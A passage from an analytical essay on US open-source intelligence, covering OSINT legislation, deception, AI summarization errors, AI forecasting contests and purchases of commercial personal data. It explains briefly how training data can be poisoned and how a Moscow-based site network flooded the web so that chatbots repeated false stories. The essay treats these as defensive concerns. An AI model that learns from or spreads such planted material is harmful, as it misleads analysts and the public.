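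That September the committee's chairman introduced the House version of the *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025). The version the committee reported in November included a title on OSINT but would not have created an agency. The Director of National Intelligence would have had to name officials responsible for training, tools, data purchases and other parts of the work. Agencies would have needed the director's approval to move significant sums out of open-source work, which would have addressed the complaint about raided budgets. They would also have had to audit their spending on open-source data and report how many people they assigned to OSINT.

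The bill would also have withheld 2 percent of a management account, about $13.5 million of the publicly authorized amount, until ODNI submitted a plan required by the 2024 intelligence act and confirmed that it had made certain updates. This suggests that ODNI was behind on earlier instructions. In the same bill, the committee proposed a National Counterintelligence Center inside ODNI with power to direct other agencies, so it was evidently willing to centralize some intelligence work, even though it chose coordination for OSINT.

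In October, data companies, former officials and the OSINT Foundation, a professional association, urged Congress to keep the open-source measures, as Defense One (2025) reported. Several of the companies sell the kind of services the measures would support. Congress dropped the measures, and the intelligence act that became law in December, as part of the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025), has no OSINT title. Its spending schedule is classified, so the public text doesn't show whether open-source budgets rose or fell.

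The new law also made one of the task force's three options harder. It repealed the Director of National Intelligence's authority to establish new national intelligence centers, so the center the task force described would now probably need an act of Congress. Lawmakers also seemed to want a smaller ODNI, as they ordered it to close its counterproliferation and biosecurity center within 180 days and to propose a target for its own staffing within 120.

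The House committee tried again in July 2026. Its fiscal 2027 bill would require ODNI to give Congress specific figures for each agency's OSINT spending and staff, according to Federal News Network's *AI, audits and OSINT featured in House intel bill* (2026). The bill would also require an evaluation of how AI could help manage open-source collection, and seek to improve sharing among agencies. Without the spending and staffing figures, Congress can't easily tell whether the "lost decade" has ended or what a new agency would cost beyond existing spending.

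The same bill would write a chief AI officer for the intelligence community into law. Haines designated one without a statute, and Federal News Network reported that by July 2026 it was unclear whether anyone still held the job. An OSINT lead who depends on the director's support could disappear in the same way. The House committee has approved the new bill, but the previous year's open-source provisions also passed committee, and Congress left them out of the final law.

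## Objections on secrecy, deception, AI errors and privacy

Spending more on open-source intelligence would achieve little if open sources lacked what officials need to know. Skeptics also doubt that analysts can trust public material, that software can interpret it reliably, and that agencies should buy some of the data that is commercially available.

### How much open sources can cover

At the CIA's 2024 roundtable, Jason Barrett, the OSINT executive, said open sources could satisfy 60 to 70 percent of US intelligence requirements. Brad Ahlskog of the DIA suggested the share might be as high as 80 percent, according to Pulju. Both ran open-source programs that wanted more money, and their figures were judgments rather than measurements. In 1991 David Gries had also used the 80 percent figure, arguing in the CIA's journal, *Studies in Intelligence*, that open sources already provided that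 share of analysts' information. Gries was estimating the share of information and Ahlskog the share of requirements, so the match may be a coincidence, or 80 percent may be a rule of thumb.

Such estimates don't show how much each requirement matters, and Pulju writes that there is no way to measure the value policymakers place on satisfying each one. The agencies' priorities run from routine coverage of quiet countries to "hard targets", the closed governments they most want to understand. If open sources answered four out of five questions, but the fifth was whether a nuclear power meant to attack, the agencies would still need much of their secret collection.

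The best-known test came in the months before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, when commercial satellite images, technical data and social media helped expose Russian deployments, as Emily Harding recounts for CSIS. The images showed an army in position but not whether Vladimir Putin would use it, and Harding writes that European governments clung to a false hope that Russia would leave Ukraine alone. The Biden administration then declassified intelligence strongly indicating that an invasion was coming. This didn't deter Russia, but it helped rally Ukraine's allies and discredit Russian cover stories in advance. Harding thinks the unclassified evidence already public probably made it easier to release the secrets.

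This fits Katz's division between open sources for the "what" and secret sources for the "why". It also shows that secret intelligence can be what a president needs most.

By one estimate Harding cites, 260,000 Ukrainians reported Russian positions through a government app in the first month of fighting. Ukrainian soldiers looked up village shops on Google Maps and phoned the owners to ask where the Russians were. Harding counts all this as open-source war, but a report sent privately to a government is closer to an informant's tip than to public information. Similarly, when Bellingcat, a group of online investigators, identified the Russian agents who poisoned the dissident Alexei Navalny in 2020, it used leaked telephone records, which an American agency might not be able to treat as publicly available. Some famous OSINT successes therefore depended on material outside the official definition.

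The Hamas attack of October 7, 2023 also raises doubt about whether more information would prevent intelligence failures. Israeli intelligence had obtained the attack plan at least a year earlier. Months before the attack, an analyst reported that a day-long Hamas exercise matched the plan. A red team, a unit that challenges accepted views, issued four warnings that Hamas was preparing for a confrontation. The night before, the security services saw dozens of Israeli SIM cards become active. Harding blames cognitive bias, saying officials interpreted new evidence to fit what they already believed.

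Most of that evidence was secret, so the case doesn't favor open sources over clandestine ones. It does suggest that better collection of any kind may fail to prevent a surprise. To counter bias, Katz proposed software that would look for reports contradicting an analyst's draft. But Israel already had people making the contrary argument, which their superiors didn't act on, and an automated warning would be just as easy to dismiss.

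Katz and all the speakers at the roundtable also assumed that open data would keep growing, which Pulju questions. In July 2024 Russia banned its soldiers from using personal phones at the front, after press reports that phone data was revealing their positions. China has been restricting outsiders' access to information, and stronger privacy laws and encryption could reduce what is available in the West. If the governments that matter most to American intelligence get better at hiding information, open sources could answer a smaller share of the hard questions, while answering a larger share of the easy ones.

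Open-source work can also give secrets away. A company that is asked for pictures of one airfield learns that somebody in Washington is interested in it. Most participants at the roundtable thought this risk was manageable, and one joked that anyone could guess the topics on the classified list of priorities in about ten minutes. They worried more about the safety of people abroad who gather information for private firms. Janes, one such firm, has about 700 contributors and rates their access and reliability. Sam Gordy, its American head, was confident that they were safe. Others thought he underrated the danger that a foreign government would arrest such people and treat their work as outsourced American espionage.

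### Planted and fabricated evidence

An adversary that can't hide something may try to mislead whoever is looking. It can park dummy tanks where commercial satellites will photograph them, have hundreds of fake accounts describe a troop movement that never happened, or use AI to fake a video of a general giving an order. It can also interfere with the software that sorts the material, for example through what engineers call data poisoning. Most AI systems learn from large sets of examples, so someone who slips in pictures of missile launchers labeled as timber trucks may teach a system to overlook real launchers.

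Katz raised most of these dangers himself. In the October 2020 CSIS brief, he wrote that analysts would have to check the authenticity of their material, a factor "once taken for granted". He warned that an adversary could fake classified data as well as public data. He added that a hostile service might not need to break into an AI system, because convincing analysts that the system was compromised could have the same effect.

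A case from 2025 shows how false stories planted online might reach analysts through the chatbots they now use. A Moscow-based network of websites known as Pravda published more than three million articles in 2024, though it seemed to have very few human readers. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, asked ten leading chatbots about false stories the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the stories about a third of the time, and some cited Pravda's own pages as sources. NewsGuard concluded that the network was flooding the web to influence AI systems.

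*LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) found a much smaller effect, with about 5 percent of answers from four chatbots repeating disinformation. NewsGuard sells its data to AI companies and had included some prompts written to draw out false claims, so its figure is probably too high for ordinary use. But the study by Alyukov and colleagues isn't entirely reassuring for intelligence agencies. They thought chatbots relied on Pravda mainly when reputable outlets had published little on a subject, and intelligence analysts often ask about such subjects, like the loyalties of one garrison commander.

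The usual reply is that careful analysts can catch much of this deception. Pulju notes that CIA writers stressed in 1969 and 1975 that seeing through Soviet and Chinese propaganda took deep expertise. One described how analysts identified Chinese officers by counting the pockets on their uniforms after the army abolished insignia. In the final CSIS report, the task force suggested that analysts with security clearances check major open-source findings against classified ones. Katz also expected software to help detect deepfakes, though forgers can use the same advances to make better ones.

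Checking against classified reports is probably the strongest of these defenses, but it weakens the claim that outsiders can match the agencies, since outsiders don't have those reports. Secret intelligence can also be wrong. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American officials relied on an Iraqi defector, code-named Curveball, who had invented his account of mobile weapons laboratories. Few people could question him because the source was secret, whereas thousands of strangers can at least try to expose a false video on a public website.

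### Errors by the software

OSIRIS, the CIA tool that summarizes open sources, became operational in 2023 and is available across the intelligence community, according to Pulju. Harding told the roundtable that tools like it could also identify biases in sources. The CIA doesn't appear to have published how often OSIRIS's summaries are wrong, so outsiders can judge its accuracy only by how similar systems perform.

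In *Move Over JARVIS, Meet OSCAR*, a 2022 CSIS paper, Harding proposed a system of "open-source, cloud-based, AI-enabled reporting" and wrote that it could save an analyst as much as 364 hours a year (seven hours a week) "by some estimates". The number seems to come from a 2019 study by Deloitte, a consulting firm that works for intelligence agencies. Deloitte modeled the tasks in an analyst's job and projected how much time AI could save on them, so the figure is a forecast and an upper limit. Nobody had timed analysts using such a system. Amazon Web Services, which sells cloud computing to the agencies, paid for Harding's paper.

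AI saves analysts less time if they must check its work for mistakes. In its final CSIS report, the task force worried about "brittleness", meaning that AI can fail in strange ways when conditions change slightly. For example, a program trained to count tanks in desert photographs might miss the same tanks under snow. Katz also warned that analysts could build their own assumptions into a system when framing the problem and choosing its data.

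Language models have since become far more flexible, but they sometimes state things that aren't true. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, measures how often a model guesses when it doesn't know a fact. In *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026), it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, at its maximum effort setting, gave wrong answers to 59 percent of the questions it couldn't answer correctly and declined to answer the rest. In October it had found guessing rates of 50 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 4 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

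These rates come from a test of factual knowledge, and a model may do better when it summarizes a document it has been given. But the gap between models is so wide that an agency's choice of model could matter as much as its training of analysts. Harding writes in the later CSIS essay that an AI system that can condense ten years of a leader's speeches in ten minutes is invaluable, while one that "hallucinates preparations for a coup is exceedingly dangerous".

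The intelligence community has rules meant to make such errors easier to trace. According to the website Pangea Research, the community's sourcing standard for open-source work, first issued in 2017 and since revised, covers how to cite social media posts, document the use of AI tools, and handle data repackaged by commercial providers. A reader who can see that a sentence came from a machine summary and can open the original post has some chance of catching a mistake. These rules partly provide the explanations Katz thought analysts would need, but a record that an analyst used AI doesn't show how the model reached its answer.

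Katz thought open-source tools might partly take over forecasting, and this is where AI has advanced most clearly beyond what he could show in 2020. In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (October 2026). The contest is open to people and machines, and no AI had won it before.

Metaculus also compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI systems on questions from May to August 2026. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Ben Wilson (December 2026) reported a statistical tie. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, down from about 20 points a year earlier.

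The task force proposed forecasting tournaments (R14) that would have compared people, AI models and combinations of the two, and would also have compared open and secret sources. These contests resemble the first half of that proposal. The 2026 results suggest that a modern open-source team would probably be a serious competitor, but they don't show whether it would win, because neither contest tested analysts with access to secrets.

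The result would also depend on which questions were chosen. A public contest needs questions whose answers become public, such as whether a government will fall by August. Secret intelligence may be most useful on questions that no contest could score for years, such as whether a country has secretly restarted a weapons program. An agency running R14 could include some of those questions, since it might eventually learn the answers.

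### Buying data about people

Open-source intelligence that works well could itself be a problem when the data describes private individuals. In 2018 the Supreme Court ruled in *Carpenter v. United States* that the government generally needs a warrant to get a long record of a phone's movements from the phone company. A data broker may sell similar records, collected through apps, to anyone who pays. In January 2021, the month the task force published its final report, the DIA told Senator Ron Wyden that it didn't read *Carpenter* as requiring a warrant for data it bought.

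McKenna (2023) wrote in *Why US agencies buy personal info and what it means* that the law was "largely silent" on such purchases. An advisory group to the Director of National Intelligence had examined the practice in a report completed in January 2022, which ODNI released in June 2023. Harding quotes its finding that commercial data includes sensitive information "on nearly everyone". The group wrote that in the past an agency could have obtained such information, if at all, only by targeting a particular person for a stated reason. Someone could use it to damage a person's reputation, emotional well-being or physical safety. The group recommended that agencies catalog what they buy and adopt clearer rules for handling it. Wyden called for legislation to restrict government purchases and the companies that sell the data, according to AlterNet's *'Commercially available data' creates 'dual-edged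 sword for US government agencies'*.

AI makes the privacy objection stronger. People once had some protection because nobody could read through billions of phone locations. Katz's case rests on software that can find patterns in that much data, and the same software could identify who attended a protest or visited a clinic. Patel (2026), in *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole*, warns that access to commercial language models gives the Pentagon a powerful surveillance tool that it could use against Americans.

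Katz offers little reply in his publications. The task force's final report has a separate chapter on ethics and governance, but its section on OSINT doesn't mention privacy. That section lists domestic law enforcement among the customers for open-source intelligence but doesn't discuss what police should be allowed to receive.

Others have argued for buying commercial data. ODNI's *Intelligence Community Policy Framework for Commercially Available Information* (2024) notes that phones, cars and household appliances all produce it, and that foreign adversaries buy it. At the roundtable, Kristin Wood, who proposed the consortium, argued that agencies need commercial data containing information about Americans to compete with China and to pursue spies and traffickers across borders. If necessary, Wood would amend the National Security Act of 1947 and perhaps create a domestic intelligence agency.

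Harding, who usually supports more open-source work, disagreed. She called Americans' privacy a "third rail" with Congress that the agencies should not touch, and Barrett tended to agree with her. Gordy said Janes follows European privacy law, which limits the intelligence it can prepare on individuals.

Foreign buyers' access to the data doesn't justify American agencies buying it too. If Chinese intelligence can buy data on American soldiers' movements, Congress has a good reason to stop the sale to everyone, as Wyden proposed. Wood's argument about crimes that cross borders is harder to answer, because a trafficker's phone may appear in the same data set as the phones of thousands of innocent people.

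ODNI chose to regulate purchases of commercial data instead of stopping them. Its rules set a common baseline but leave each agency some flexibility to suit its mission, according to the Intelligence Community's *Commercially Available Information* page. A policy memorandum has since replaced the May 2024 framework and governs how agencies access, collect and process the data. Agencies must assess and approve acquisitions of sensitive data and safeguard what they obtain. They must also report to Congress every year and to the public every two years, according to the policy tracker *Intelligence-community rules for sensitive commercial data*. In guidance applying the rules to its own units, the U.S. Space Force (2026) called commercial data "fundamentally essential" but warned that it may expose information about Americans. The rules do not require a judge's approval, and a future director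 could change them without asking Congress.

The Intercept reported in May 2025 that ODNI was planning to make commercial data easier to buy through a single web portal, where agencies could find the data, including sensitive data about Americans, and analyze it with AI tools. The portal could reduce the duplicate purchases that William Usher complained about, and might make it easier for inspectors to see who had searched for what. But it would also bring together records that were harder to misuse while agencies held them separately.

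In April 2024 the House passed the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would have stopped intelligence and law enforcement agencies from buying many kinds of personal data without a court order. The Senate never voted on it. No general ban appears to have followed by late 2026, and Patel was still describing a loophole in July 2026.

In September 2026, ODNI published its first report on the data that intelligence agencies buy. It gives statistics on how much sensitive data they acquire, along with some of the ways they use it and some of what they spend. In *Where Is Federal Law Enforcement's Data-Buying Transparency?*, Sherman (2026) argues that the report widened the transparency gap between these agencies and federal law enforcement, and calls on Congress to require law enforcement agencies to disclose what they buy and how they use it.
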